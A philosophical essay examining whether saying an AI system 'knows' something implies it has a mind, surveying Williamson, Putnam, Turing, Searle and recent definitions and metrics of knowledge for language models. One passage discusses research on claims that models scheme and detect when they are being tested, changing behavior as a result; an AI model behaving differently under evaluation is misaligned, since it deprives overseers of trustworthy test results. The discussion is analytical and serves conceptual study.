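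The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, addressed this kind of problem in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI. Many rules in criminal and civil law depend on a mental element, such as knowledge or intention. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be liable, and the people who built or used it may not have had the required knowledge or intention. As a result, the Commission warned, nobody might be liable for some harms. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but made no proposals for reform.

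## Asking what an analysis can show about machine minds

The judges in the *Quoine* case did not have to decide whether a program can know anything. People who do have to decide sometimes hope the meaning of "knows" will settle the question, because they can study a word without testing a machine. Some argue that "knows" is not a mental word, so a machine can know things without having a mind. Others argue that we are right to say machines know things, so machines must have minds. Both arguments have gaps, which we can find by distinguishing concepts from the states they pick out.

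### One state, two concepts

Williamson uses the example of a gold tooth to distinguish a state from the concepts of it. Nobody can have a gold tooth without having a tooth made of the element with atomic number 79. Williamson treats states as identical when it is impossible to be in one without being in the other, so he counts these as one state. There are still two concepts of it, because a Roman could think that her neighbour had a gold tooth, although no Roman had the concept of an atomic number.

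A mental state can fall under more than one concept. Sadness, for example, falls under the mental concept "is sad" and the non-mental concept "is sad and such that gold is the element with atomic number 79". On Williamson's definition, the first concept is enough to make sadness a mental state.

An engineer might describe a mental state without using any mental words. Suppose sadness and a certain pattern of electrical activity could never occur without each other. A description of the pattern in volts would contain no mental words, but it would still describe sadness. So we can't show that a machine has no mental states just by describing everything in it as circuits and numbers.

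Williamson uses the distinction to separate two claims about knowing and believing truly:

| | Knowing | Believing truly |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual contrast | "Knows" is a mental concept | "Believes truly" is not a mental concept |
| Metaphysical contrast | Knowing is a mental state | Believing truly is not a mental state |

Neither contrast immediately entails the other. If the conceptual contrast holds, knowing must be a mental state, since there is a mental concept of it. But believing truly might also be a mental state, because there might be another concept of it that is mental, just as "is sad" is another concept of the state that the phrase about gold describes. If the metaphysical contrast holds, "believes truly" can't be a mental concept, because then believing truly would be a mental state. But "knows" might be a non-mental concept of a mental state whose mental concept nobody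 has yet put into words.

Williamson still finds it hard to see why anyone would accept one contrast and reject the other. The extra mental concept would have to apply to exactly the same people as "believes truly" in every possible situation. With sadness, the match between the two concepts is easy to explain because the clause about gold excludes nobody. The word "truly" excludes everyone whose belief is false, so there would be no such explanation for the match.

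### From the word to the machine

The argument that a machine can know things without having a mind goes like this:

1. "Knows" is not a mental concept.
2. So knowing is not a mental state.
3. So something can know things without being in any mental state.
4. So a machine that knows things need not have a mind.

Even if the concept of knowledge is not mental, it does not strictly follow that knowing is not a mental state, since a non-mental concept can pick out a mental state. This gap matters little in practice if Williamson is right that an exact match between the two would be a bizarre coincidence. The next inference, that saying an AI system knows something therefore attributes no mental state to it, is much weaker. Murder is not a mental event, but it requires an intention to kill, and knowing might likewise require a mental state without being one.

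To repair the argument, its defender would have to show that what knowing requires besides truth is not mental. An account of knowing as storing information or having a certain ability might show this. But that account would then support the conclusion by itself, and the claim that "knows" is not a mental concept would add nothing.

The opposite argument starts from what people say:

1. We rightly say that the model knows that Paris is the capital of France.
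2. Whoever knows something is in a mental state.
3. So the model is in a mental state.
4. So the model has a mind.

The problem is the word "rightly", because a remark can be idiomatic and useful without being literally true. We rightly say that the sun sets at nine, although the sun doesn't move round the Earth, and that a phone's battery has died, although it was never alive. For the argument to work, the Paris sentence must be literally true, and "knows" must have the same sense in it as in the premise that knowers are in mental states. But anyone who doubts that the model has mental states will also doubt that the sentence is literally true in that sense.

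According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view in their book *Going the Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a range of attitudes and abilities to them together. This is a better argument than one that relies on a single sentence containing "knows". But it also depends on the claim that anything we can best make sense of this way really has those attitudes, and philosophers disagree about that.

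*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) attributes beliefs and knowledge to AI systems "without being committed" to attributing mind or consciousness to them. According to the paper, the most common philosophical account treats belief as a mental state. If "belief" has that meaning when applied to an AI system, the paper is committed to attributing a mental state to the system. Its disclaimer can still hold if "belief" refers only to the causal model the paper uses to represent the system's view of the world, or if having a mind requires more than having a mental state.

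In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers separates explaining AI systems from finding out whether they have genuine mental states such as beliefs and desires. He thinks notions of representation are extremely useful for explaining these systems. On this approach, a researcher can write that a model represents Paris as the capital of France without determining whether the model has genuine mental states.

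### Whether the word "robot" excludes feeling

In 1959, Paul Ziff tried to settle a similar question, whether robots can have feelings, by looking at what we call the machine. He argued that they can't, because they are mechanisms and only living creatures can literally have feelings. He pointed out that a robot can break down but can't be dead. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, observes that this argument does not depend on any particular technology. If Ziff was right, no improvement in robots since 1959 could have made a difference.

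*Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Alan Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a similar point about the word "machine". It argues that we hesitate to say machines can think because we use "machine" for things without intelligence or consciousness. On this view, the puzzle comes partly from how we use the word.

We can't learn what a particular object is like from definitions like these. By definition, no bachelor has a wife, but if we discover that Tom, whom everyone calls a bachelor, secretly married last year, we stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, if "robot" means something without feelings, then a thing that was built in a factory and had feelings would not be a robot, whatever its makers called it. We would have to find out whether it had feelings before we could know whether the word applied.

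Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports Ziff's answer to this from a conversation. Ziff argued that we can tell whether something is alive by examining its structure. If a flower in the garden turns out to consist of gears, wheels and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant, however well it imitates a flower. A thing that isn't alive can't be conscious, so we can also rule out consciousness by examining its structure.

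Putnam replied that structure matters so much with flowers because they don't do much. He thought the organisation of behaviour should count for more with something that looks and behaves like an animal, and especially like a person. He also imagined two artificial people with the same psychology, one made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, we might have to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam didn't think the meaning of "alive" required this.

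Putnam's other objection was that we can imagine a robot thinking, hating people or falling in love, as science fiction writers often do, but nobody can imagine a married bachelor. If the meaning of "robot" ruled out feelings the way "bachelor" rules out having a wife, a robot in love should be just as hard to imagine. This is good evidence that the idea isn't contradictory, though people can seem to imagine impossible things. It doesn't show that any robot could really fall in love, and Putnam didn't say it did.

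Ziff's conclusion still has defenders. In *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (1994), Douglas Long reviews Ziff's appeal to the way we talk, then looks to the kind of thing a machine is for a deeper reason not to attribute minds to machines. This approach is more promising than an appeal to usage. To apply to the Paris sentence, though, the reason would also have to explain why only living things can know, which doesn't follow from the claim that only living things can feel.

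### Putnam's decision

Putnam held that the meaning of our words does not settle whether machines have minds. He imagined a robot called Oscar that is psychologically isomorphic to human beings, meaning that the same psychological laws apply to Oscar as to us. Acting like a person isn't enough. Oscar's internal states must also relate to one another, and to what Oscar senses and does, as our beliefs, wishes and sensations do.

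Putnam wrote that Oscar "knows" things, using what he called raised-eyebrow quotation marks. Oscar's "knowing" plays the part in Oscar's behaviour that knowing plays in ours. Putnam thought it might not be knowing, because Oscar might not be conscious. He found that all the arguments for and against Oscar being conscious failed. For example, people say that Oscar is only an artefact that does what its designers planned. But if we discovered that superintelligent beings had made us and foreseen every word we say, we would not conclude that we had never been conscious.

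Putnam then supposed that robots like Oscar build machines of their own, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. This philosopher already knows how ROBOTS work and which psychological laws they obey, and Putnam saw no reason to think any further fact was hidden. The robots only have to choose whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow members of their linguistic community or as machines. He thought we are in the same position with Oscar. Whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and until we decide, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false.

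Putnam preferred to extend the concept of consciousness to robots like Oscar. He thought it as silly to discriminate between beings by the hardness of their parts as by the colour of their skin. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, found him too ready to "give robots the vote". Albritton granted that people who met a robot that talked incessantly might helplessly accept it as one of themselves, but he doubted that it was clear what this acceptance would amount to.

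Putnam's view that we have to decide whether Oscar has mental states is hard to believe about pain. If Oscar's hand is in a fire, whether it hurts does not seem to depend on our decision. Putnam would answer that this assumes Oscar either has or lacks an extra property beyond all the physical and psychological facts. His view is easier to accept for knowing, if knowing doesn't require consciousness. In that case, Oscar has states that do everything knowing does for us, and little is left to decide except whether to write "knows" without quotation marks.

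Putnam's conclusion doesn't apply directly to a language model, because it covers only robots that share our psychology. We have to discover whether a model's states are related to one another in anything like the way ours are. If people decide, after all the facts are in, to say that the model "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, their decision will change how they use the word and treat the model, but it won't change the model's state.

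### Turing's prediction

People may make a decision of this kind gradually, without noticing, as they get used to talking about machines in a new way. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

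People now say every day that AI systems know things, although others still contradict them. This usage doesn't prove that machines think, and Turing warned against treating it as proof. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, he wrote, we could find it by a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed asking instead whether a machine could do well in an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

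The history of the word "computer" shows how little a change of usage can prove. In the same paper, Turing wrote of "a human computer", a person who works out sums on paper. The word later came to apply almost entirely to machines, without anyone discovering that the machines were people. Turing predicted a change of educated opinion as well as usage, and opinion can change for good reasons. If it does, those reasons are the evidence that machines think, and we should examine them directly.

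### The calculator that thinks

A more ambitious argument from ordinary words uses only two premises, both of which sound like common sense. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate an argument that Hauser had presented in 1991 about his pocket calculator, which he calls Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people would reject the conclusion, perhaps by saying that Cal doesn't really calculate. Hauser considers several reasons they might give. One is that Cal isn't conscious. He replies that if consciousness were the test for thinking, we would have to doubt whether other people think, since we can't observe their consciousness. Another is that Cal has no will of its own. Hauser answers that we can't show that people are free in a way computers aren't without relying on each person's inner sense of freedom,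 which nobody else can check.

A third reason, from Fred Dretske, is that Cal's symbols mean nothing to Cal. The word "dog" means something to us partly because the sight and sound of dogs can prompt us to use it, and Dretske thought computers lacked such connections. Hauser replies that by the same standard, many of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little to her, since she could neither see nor hear. Besides, nobody can see or hear a number, so it is unclear what connection with numbers Cal is missing.

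Finally, someone might say that calculating counts as thinking only in a creature with many other mental abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop, Sparky, that does sums by the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky adds and Cal doesn't, merely because Sparky can also do other things.

Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates, but he distinguishes minimal thinking (having at least one mental ability) from maximal thinking (having all or most of them). He accepts that Cal thinks in the minimal sense and finds this unexciting. Cal does not think in the maximal sense, because arithmetic alone is not enough. It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and we can't reasonably say that it "knows" what adding is, or what the number 1 is.

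Hauser denies that "think" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass, but "contains water" means the same for both. Hauser has more mental abilities than his cat, who knows where her food bowl is but can't multiply, and he supposes that they both think in the same sense. He says that if thinking required the abilities that Rapaport's maximal sense demands, cats would not think at all.

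Hauser seems to be right that a difference of degree doesn't make a word ambiguous. But his argument can fail even if neither "thinking" nor "calculating" is ambiguous. Compare:

1. Playing chess is a hobby.
2. This program plays chess.
3. So this program has a hobby.

"Plays chess" may mean the same for the program as for its human opponents. The mistake is to assume that what is true of people who play chess for pleasure is true of everything that plays chess. "Calculating is thinking" may be similar. It is obviously true of people, who have to think to calculate, but Hauser needs it to be true of whatever calculates. He could reply that chess is a hobby only because of people's reasons for playing it, whereas calculating is thinking because of what calculating is. That may be so, but it needs an argument, and our confidence that people think when they do sums isn't one.

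The same problem arises if we replace "Calculating is thinking" with "Knowing is a mental state", and "Cal calculates" with "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France". We learned that knowing is a mental state by thinking about people, so we can't assume that this is true of everything we now say "knows" something, even though both statements may sound obvious.

### Doors that know when to open

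John Searle would reject Hauser's claim that Cal calculates and, according to Hauser, would say that Cal does only "as-if" calculating. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) points out that we say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not how to divide. He considers these remarks metaphorical and holds that the door literally understands nothing at all. He suggests that we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and that our doing so shows nothing about the tools themselves.

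Searle's examples show that saying "knows" of a machine need not attribute anything mental to it. He needed a different argument to show which remarks about machines are metaphorical. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He is running a program but still understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

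Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can object that something going on in the man might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, but Searle thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology would find this plausible. The two sides now disagree about what understanding requires and whether the room provides it, and no longer about how we use the word "understands".

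Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deflating Deflationism* that when scientists write that a language model knows something, we should take the statement literally unless there is a more plausible way to read it. We can easily replace the sentence about the door by saying that the cell makes the door open when someone approaches. A short replacement for the Paris sentence is harder to find, since it would have to cover everything the model can say and do about the capital of France. But this might show only that a language model is more complicated than a door.

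Grzankowski and colleagues also hold that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding mental states, such as knowledge, belief and desire, to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They advise more caution about consciousness. This is the most defensible way to argue from what people say to what machines are like, because it treats our habits of speech as evidence rather than proof. But the argument depends on knowledge being undemanding. Someone who thinks, as Cook Wilson did, that knowledge is a capacity for conscious awareness will not agree that we can attribute knowledge freely while being cautious about consciousness.

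### A weak test and a strong conclusion

Most mistakes about machine knowledge need no theory about concepts. A machine passes a test for "knows" in an undemanding sense, and someone then draws a conclusion that follows only in a demanding one. For example:

1. When asked, the model says that Paris is the capital of France.
2. So the model knows that Paris is the capital of France.
3. So if it tells someone that the capital is Lyon, it is lying.

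If "knows" means only that the model can produce the right answer, the test supports the claim that the model knows it. But a liar also believes that what he says is false and intends to mislead, and the test did not check for that belief or intention.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that AI systems scheme against the people who use them. In one kind of experiment, researchers show a model transcripts of conversations and ask whether each comes from a test or from ordinary use. Models do far better than chance. Some researchers report this by saying that models "know" when someone is testing them, which suggests that the models are aware of their own situation. Summerfield and colleagues consider this a mistake, and compare it to saying that an image classifier "knows" whether it is indoors when it has only sorted pictures.

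This is a fair criticism of the inference from sorting transcripts, but it doesn't show that models never know they are in a test. A model that remarks mid-task that this is probably a test, and changes its behavior as a result, has done something harder than sorting transcripts. How much more this shows about what the model knows depends on what produced the remark and the change.

The weak sense of "knows" is harmless on its own. Summerfield and colleagues use it themselves when they describe an experiment in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. They write that the model clearly knows the right answer, since it readily gives that answer under other instructions. Here "knows" means little more than that the model can give the answer. The evidence supports that, but not the further conclusion that the model privately believes one thing while saying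 another.

People also make the reverse mistake. A patient who is sure that language models have no minds might conclude that a model knows nothing about medicines, and ignore its warning that two tablets are dangerous together. The patient may be right that the model knows nothing, in a sense of "knows" that requires a mind. But whether to heed the warning depends on how reliable the model is about medicines, and something can be reliable without having a mind, as a smoke alarm is.

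## Choosing a definition of knowledge for language models

A researcher can avoid drawing strong conclusions from a weak test by defining "knows" in advance. Computer scientists did this for simpler machines decades ago, and philosophers and AI researchers have since done it for language models. Some of their definitions keep belief and justification from the traditional analysis of knowledge. Others keep only truth, and a few don't require truth either.

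### Shanahan's warning

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) was an early warning about applying the word "know" to language models. In its example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice might say that both knew, but Shanahan doubted that the word would mean the same thing in the two cases. Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his reply will affect what she believes. He could also check it in a book or ask someone else. The language model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next.

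Shanahan accepted that a model might "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". But he thought it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody could know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything.

The nursery rhyme shows that knowing which words come next differs from knowing a fact, but not that a model can do only the first. Shanahan thought so mainly because a model by itself has no access to a world against which to check its words. A schoolteacher in a room without books or a telephone can't check anything either, but she still knows the capital of France. Shanahan replies that something has beliefs about the world only if it has a general ability to revise them in light of evidence from the world. The teacher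 has that ability even when she can't use it, whereas BOT never had it.

He had no objection to saying that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had drawn a similar distinction, using "belief" rather than "knowledge" because its subject was the beliefs *of* language models and not the knowledge *in* them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) illustrates the difference with tracks in the snow. We can learn from the tracks which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. The paper also sets out an argument that language models are different from the snow: they can say what the capital of France is, so we naturally take them to know it, and so they have beliefs.

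Readers often thought Shanahan was claiming that language models are merely word predictors and could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denied this and said that his point was about how to use words. He says that "believes" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot, unlike a person, can't go and see whether a pot is full of water when asked. Less caution is needed as developers give a system vision, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and then a robot's body. Many systems in everyday use now have the first two, so his 2022 warning applies to them less strongly than it did to BOT.

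### Five definitions from epistemology

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took the opposite approach. They collected definitions of knowledge from philosophy and wrote each one as a formula that could apply to a language model. Most of the formulas build on a standard logic of knowledge called S4. If Kp means that the model knows p, S4 has three principles:

- Kp → p: whatever the model knows is true.
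- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq): if it knows that p implies q, and knows p, it knows q.
- Kp → KKp: if it knows p, it knows that it knows p.

S4 is weaker than S5, the logic of the information sense, because S4 allows something to not know p without knowing that it doesn't. Each definition adds to these principles or replaces them. In the table, Bp means that the model believes p, and t : p means that t is a justification for p.

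| Definition | What the formulas require | Belief? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Kp → B⁺p, where B⁺p → ((p → q) → B⁺q) | Yes, in an extended sense |
| Justified true belief | Kp → t : p, added to true belief | Yes |
| Knowledge as basic | A new operator, †, whose contents must be consistent | Not mentioned |
| Virtue | Kp → t : p, where t comes from an intellectual virtue | Yes |
| Prediction | Kp → Bp and P(Bq given p → q) > 0.95, plus practical usefulness | Yes |

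The first definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. To make this plausible, he needed a demanding notion of belief, written B⁺, on which someone who believes something also believes what follows from it. The formula for B⁺ contains an arrow, and logicians usually read "p → q" as true whenever q is true. That reading makes the formula too strong, because a model that believes⁺ that Paris is the capital of France would have to believe⁺ every truth, including truths about tomorrow's weather. The arrow therefore has to mean something narrower, such as that q follows from p by reasoning.

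The prediction definition is a looser version of the same idea, requiring only that the model *probably* believes what follows from p, with 0.95 as an example threshold. Suppose a tester writes down 40 consequences of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such as that Lyon isn't the capital and, given some geography, that the capital lies on the Seine. A model that accepts 39 of them scores 0.975 and passes this part of the definition, while one that accepts 37 scores 0.925 and fails. The result depends heavily on which 40 consequences the tester thought of.

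The third definition, †, is meant for people who, like Williamson, think that knowledge is not built out of other things. But Williamson thinks that only truths can be known, and Fierro and colleagues suggest that this principle would not apply to †. Their definition is closer to a store of consistent information than to his mental state. Showing that a model satisfies † does not show that the model knows anything on the knowledge-first view.

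Four of the five definitions include belief, and if "belief" has its ordinary meaning, a model that satisfies any of those four is in a mental state. The formulas don't define belief, though. A tester who counts a model as believing whatever it says when asked removes the mental condition, even though the formula stays the same. Similarly, t : p means that p has a justification but doesn't specify what would count as one for a language model. It could be the training text that led to the answer, or the reasons the model gives when asked.

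Fierro and colleagues also proposed ways to test models against the definitions, and illustrated them with questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024. It said that mammals do not lay eggs, that platypuses do lay eggs, and that platypuses are mammals. Each answer sounds confident and two of them are right, but they can't all be true. On the true-belief definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because it also accepts that mammals do not lay eggs but rejects the obvious consequence that platypuses don't. Many schoolchildren would make the same mistake, and we would probably say that they do know platypuses are mammals but haven't worked out what follows from their beliefs. When the questioner asked the model to explain its answer step by step, it listed fur and milk as reasons for calling the platypus a mammal and put egg-laying among its unusual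 features, which is a respectable justification. The model may therefore count as knowing that platypuses are mammals on a test that asks for reasons, but not on a test of consequences.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists in 2024 to find out which definitions of knowledge they prefer. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, showed them an example, asked them to rate informal versions of the definitions, and then asked whether language models can be said to know things. The survey helps show what specialists probably mean when they write that a model knows something, but it can't establish whether a model meets the definition they prefer.

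### A score for knowing the capital of France

Most AI researchers want something they can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the capital of France is one of their examples. Their definition works as follows:

1. List different wordings of the question, the correct answers in all their forms, and the plausible wrong answers, which here are the names of other cities.
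2. Give every answer a score, such as the probability that the model produces it when asked the question.
3. Form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. For each wording, K_q is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score.
4. Average K_q over the wordings to get K, the degree to which the model knows the fact. Knowledge is perfect if K = 1.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

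| Answer | "What is the capital of France?" | "Which city is the capital of France?" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The city of Paris | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Lyon | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 |

There are two correct answers and two wrong ones, so each wording has four pairs. With the first wording, "Paris" ranks above both wrong answers, but "The city of Paris" ranks above only London, because its probability of 0.02 is less than the other wrong answer's 0.03. So K_q = 3/4. With the second wording, the correct answer ranks higher in all four pairs, so K_q = 1. The average is K = 0.875. By this definition the model's knowledge is imperfect, although its most likely answer to both wordings is "Paris". It scores below 1 only because it seldom uses a long-winded phrase, and most people wouldn't say that a person who seldom used it knew the answer any less.

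Suppose that France moves its capital to Lyon. The model and its probabilities stay the same, but "Lyon" is now the only correct answer in the table. With the first wording, "Lyon" is more probable than "The city of Paris" and "London" but not "Paris", so the score is 2/3. With the second, it is more probable than only "London", so the score is 1/3. The average falls from 0.875 to 0.5. This definition therefore keeps the truth condition, through the researcher's list of correct answers. It has no belief condition, justification condition or other mental condition, so a printed table of cities with numbers beside them could get a perfect score.

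A system that scored answers at random would get about 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model half knows the capital. A perfect score can also mislead. A model that answered "I don't know" 97% of the time, "Paris" 2% and "Lyon" 1% would get one, because "Paris" beats "Lyon" and "I don't know" isn't counted, since it isn't the name of a city. Gekhman and colleagues have an extended version for cases where an answer of the wrong kind gets the highest score.

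*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes a simpler test of the same sort. It compares the surprisal a model assigns to "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after the words "The capital of France is". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the answer with the lowest surprisal is the most probable one.

The score can also come from the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether an answer was correct, using different questions from those in the test. They compared the classifier with the model's output probabilities on three models, with about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a certain book or whom someone married. The classifier found more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for one model and 14% for another.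 For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. It goes further than the case of Kate, the student who panicked in her exam, because she at least wrote down the right date. One could say that a model that never names the author in a thousand tries doesn't know who wrote the book, and that the classifier has learned to infer the answer from something in the model. Gekhman and colleagues can reply that the classifier saw none of the test answers in training, so the information about them must come from the model. That is a good reason to say there is knowledge in the model, but calling it the model's own knowledge requires showing that the model uses the information.

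### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies worked out in 1990 for earlier neural networks. Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up in a store, as a program might look up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside. We learn little from conformity, because the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils.

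Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs mean something. For a language model, they are words.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through the same inner mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share some property that makes the system send them to that mechanism.

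Two networks might both answer "Paris" to a hundred different questions about the French capital, one by using a single mechanism for all of them and the other by storing a hundred separate question-and-answer pairs. Only the first has tacit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. We can tell the networks apart by altering them, but not by asking the hundred questions. Changing the first network's mechanism so that it yields "Berlin" should change all hundred answers, while changing one pair in the second will change only one.

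Davies thought that networks of this general kind would fail the third condition. They represent a word by a pattern of activity that varies with its context, so "coffee" has different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two inputs may have no property in common. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and she argues that this is enough for a model to process similar questions in the same way.

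Her evidence for the second condition comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where they then rewrote what seemed to be a stored association. After they edited the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model's output also placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The edits usually affected other wordings of the same fact and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if they had changed a common factor.

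Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not spread to other wordings, and some affected facts they should have left alone. A 2023 study by Peter Hase and others found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the tracing method may not locate the mechanism. The mechanism may also be spread over several layers. Still, this is better evidence than a list of correct answers, because it bears on why the model gives them.

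Davies's conditions include neither belief nor justification. Budding mentions that some philosophers refuse to call tacit knowledge "knowledge", but she sets that dispute aside. These philosophers object partly because knowing the capital of France seems to require concepts of France and of a capital, and partly because beliefs can guide many kinds of thought and action while tacit knowledge often serves only one. Davies's conditions don't include truth either. After the edit, the mechanism that yields "Berlin" for questions about the Eiffel Tower meets them as well as the original mechanism did. So we would have to say that the model tacitly knows something false, or add truth as a condition.

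Nothing in the three conditions is obviously mental. Suppose a lift has buttons marked "0", "G" and "Lobby", which all work through one relay that also lights a sign saying "Ground floor". The buttons and the sign mean something, and cutting the relay would disable all three buttons. The lift seems to know tacitly that the lobby is on the ground floor, but nobody would say that it has a mind. A language model has far more such mechanisms, and they interact. A functionalist may count some of those interactions as mental, but for reasons beyond Davies's conditions.

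### Knowledge as a set of abilities

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have, and ask how the two are related. A model that gives appropriate answers may have learned the structure of the task, which may in turn reflect the structure of the things the task is about.

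In January 2026 Paul proposed a concept of knowledge that starts from having information and using it to guide action, with a taxonomy of knowers that runs from worms to machines. This starting point is close to Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's view of knowledge as a capacity to use information. Paul's concept requires neither belief nor justification, as one would expect if it is meant to cover worms. A worm that turns away from a harmful chemical may have information about the chemical and act on it, but it would be odd to ask what evidence the worm had. Here too, whether the capacity is mental depends on what counts as action.

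In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project of choosing a definition of knowledge for language models. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People use these tools to find their way and to calculate, and the knowledge belongs to the people. They see language models as tools too, which perform only our tasks and have none of their own.

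Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction is not understanding. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red, can learn to predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside is causing them. They think people acquire the idea of a cause by acting in the world, and that no amount of prediction could supply it.

The example of the lights is convincing about causal knowledge, but the sentence about Paris doesn't ascribe causal knowledge. A six-year-old can know that Paris is the capital of France with hardly any idea of how it became the capital. The comparison with tools is more relevant, though being a tool doesn't by itself exclude knowing. A tourist may use a guide purely as a means of getting to the Louvre, and the guide still knows where it is. The comparison therefore depends on whether the model, unlike the guide, lacks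 aims and actions of its own. Goddu and colleagues say that it lacks both, and that language models do not really do anything at all. That claim was easier to defend about a program that only continued a text than about one that searches, writes and tests code, and changes its plan when a test fails. They could answer that such a program still does all this for our purposes, not its own.

### Assessing the answer and not the model

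Some critics of what chatbots tell users don't need to settle whether chatbots know anything. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) holds that language models have no beliefs, but that we can still judge their outputs as claims to knowledge. The output "The capital of France is Paris" functions as such a claim, whatever is going on inside the model. If a model tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday without any tracking data, the claim is unjustified, and we can criticise it without supposing that anyone meant to deceive.

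This approach drops belief and keeps something like the justification condition. A claim should be no more confident than the evidence available to the system allows. DeVilling gives the example of a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence is accurate. But if it states all 50 answers with no sign of doubt, a user who trusts them will be wrong 30% of the time.

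We already judge other things in this way. A printed railway timetable can contain unjustified claims if the company issued it before fixing the times, even though nobody thinks the timetable has beliefs. For the same reason, the approach replaces the sentence "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" rather than giving it a meaning. The replacement is roughly that the model's claim about the capital of France is well supported, which is often all the speaker needed to say.

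### Whether the new definitions change the subject

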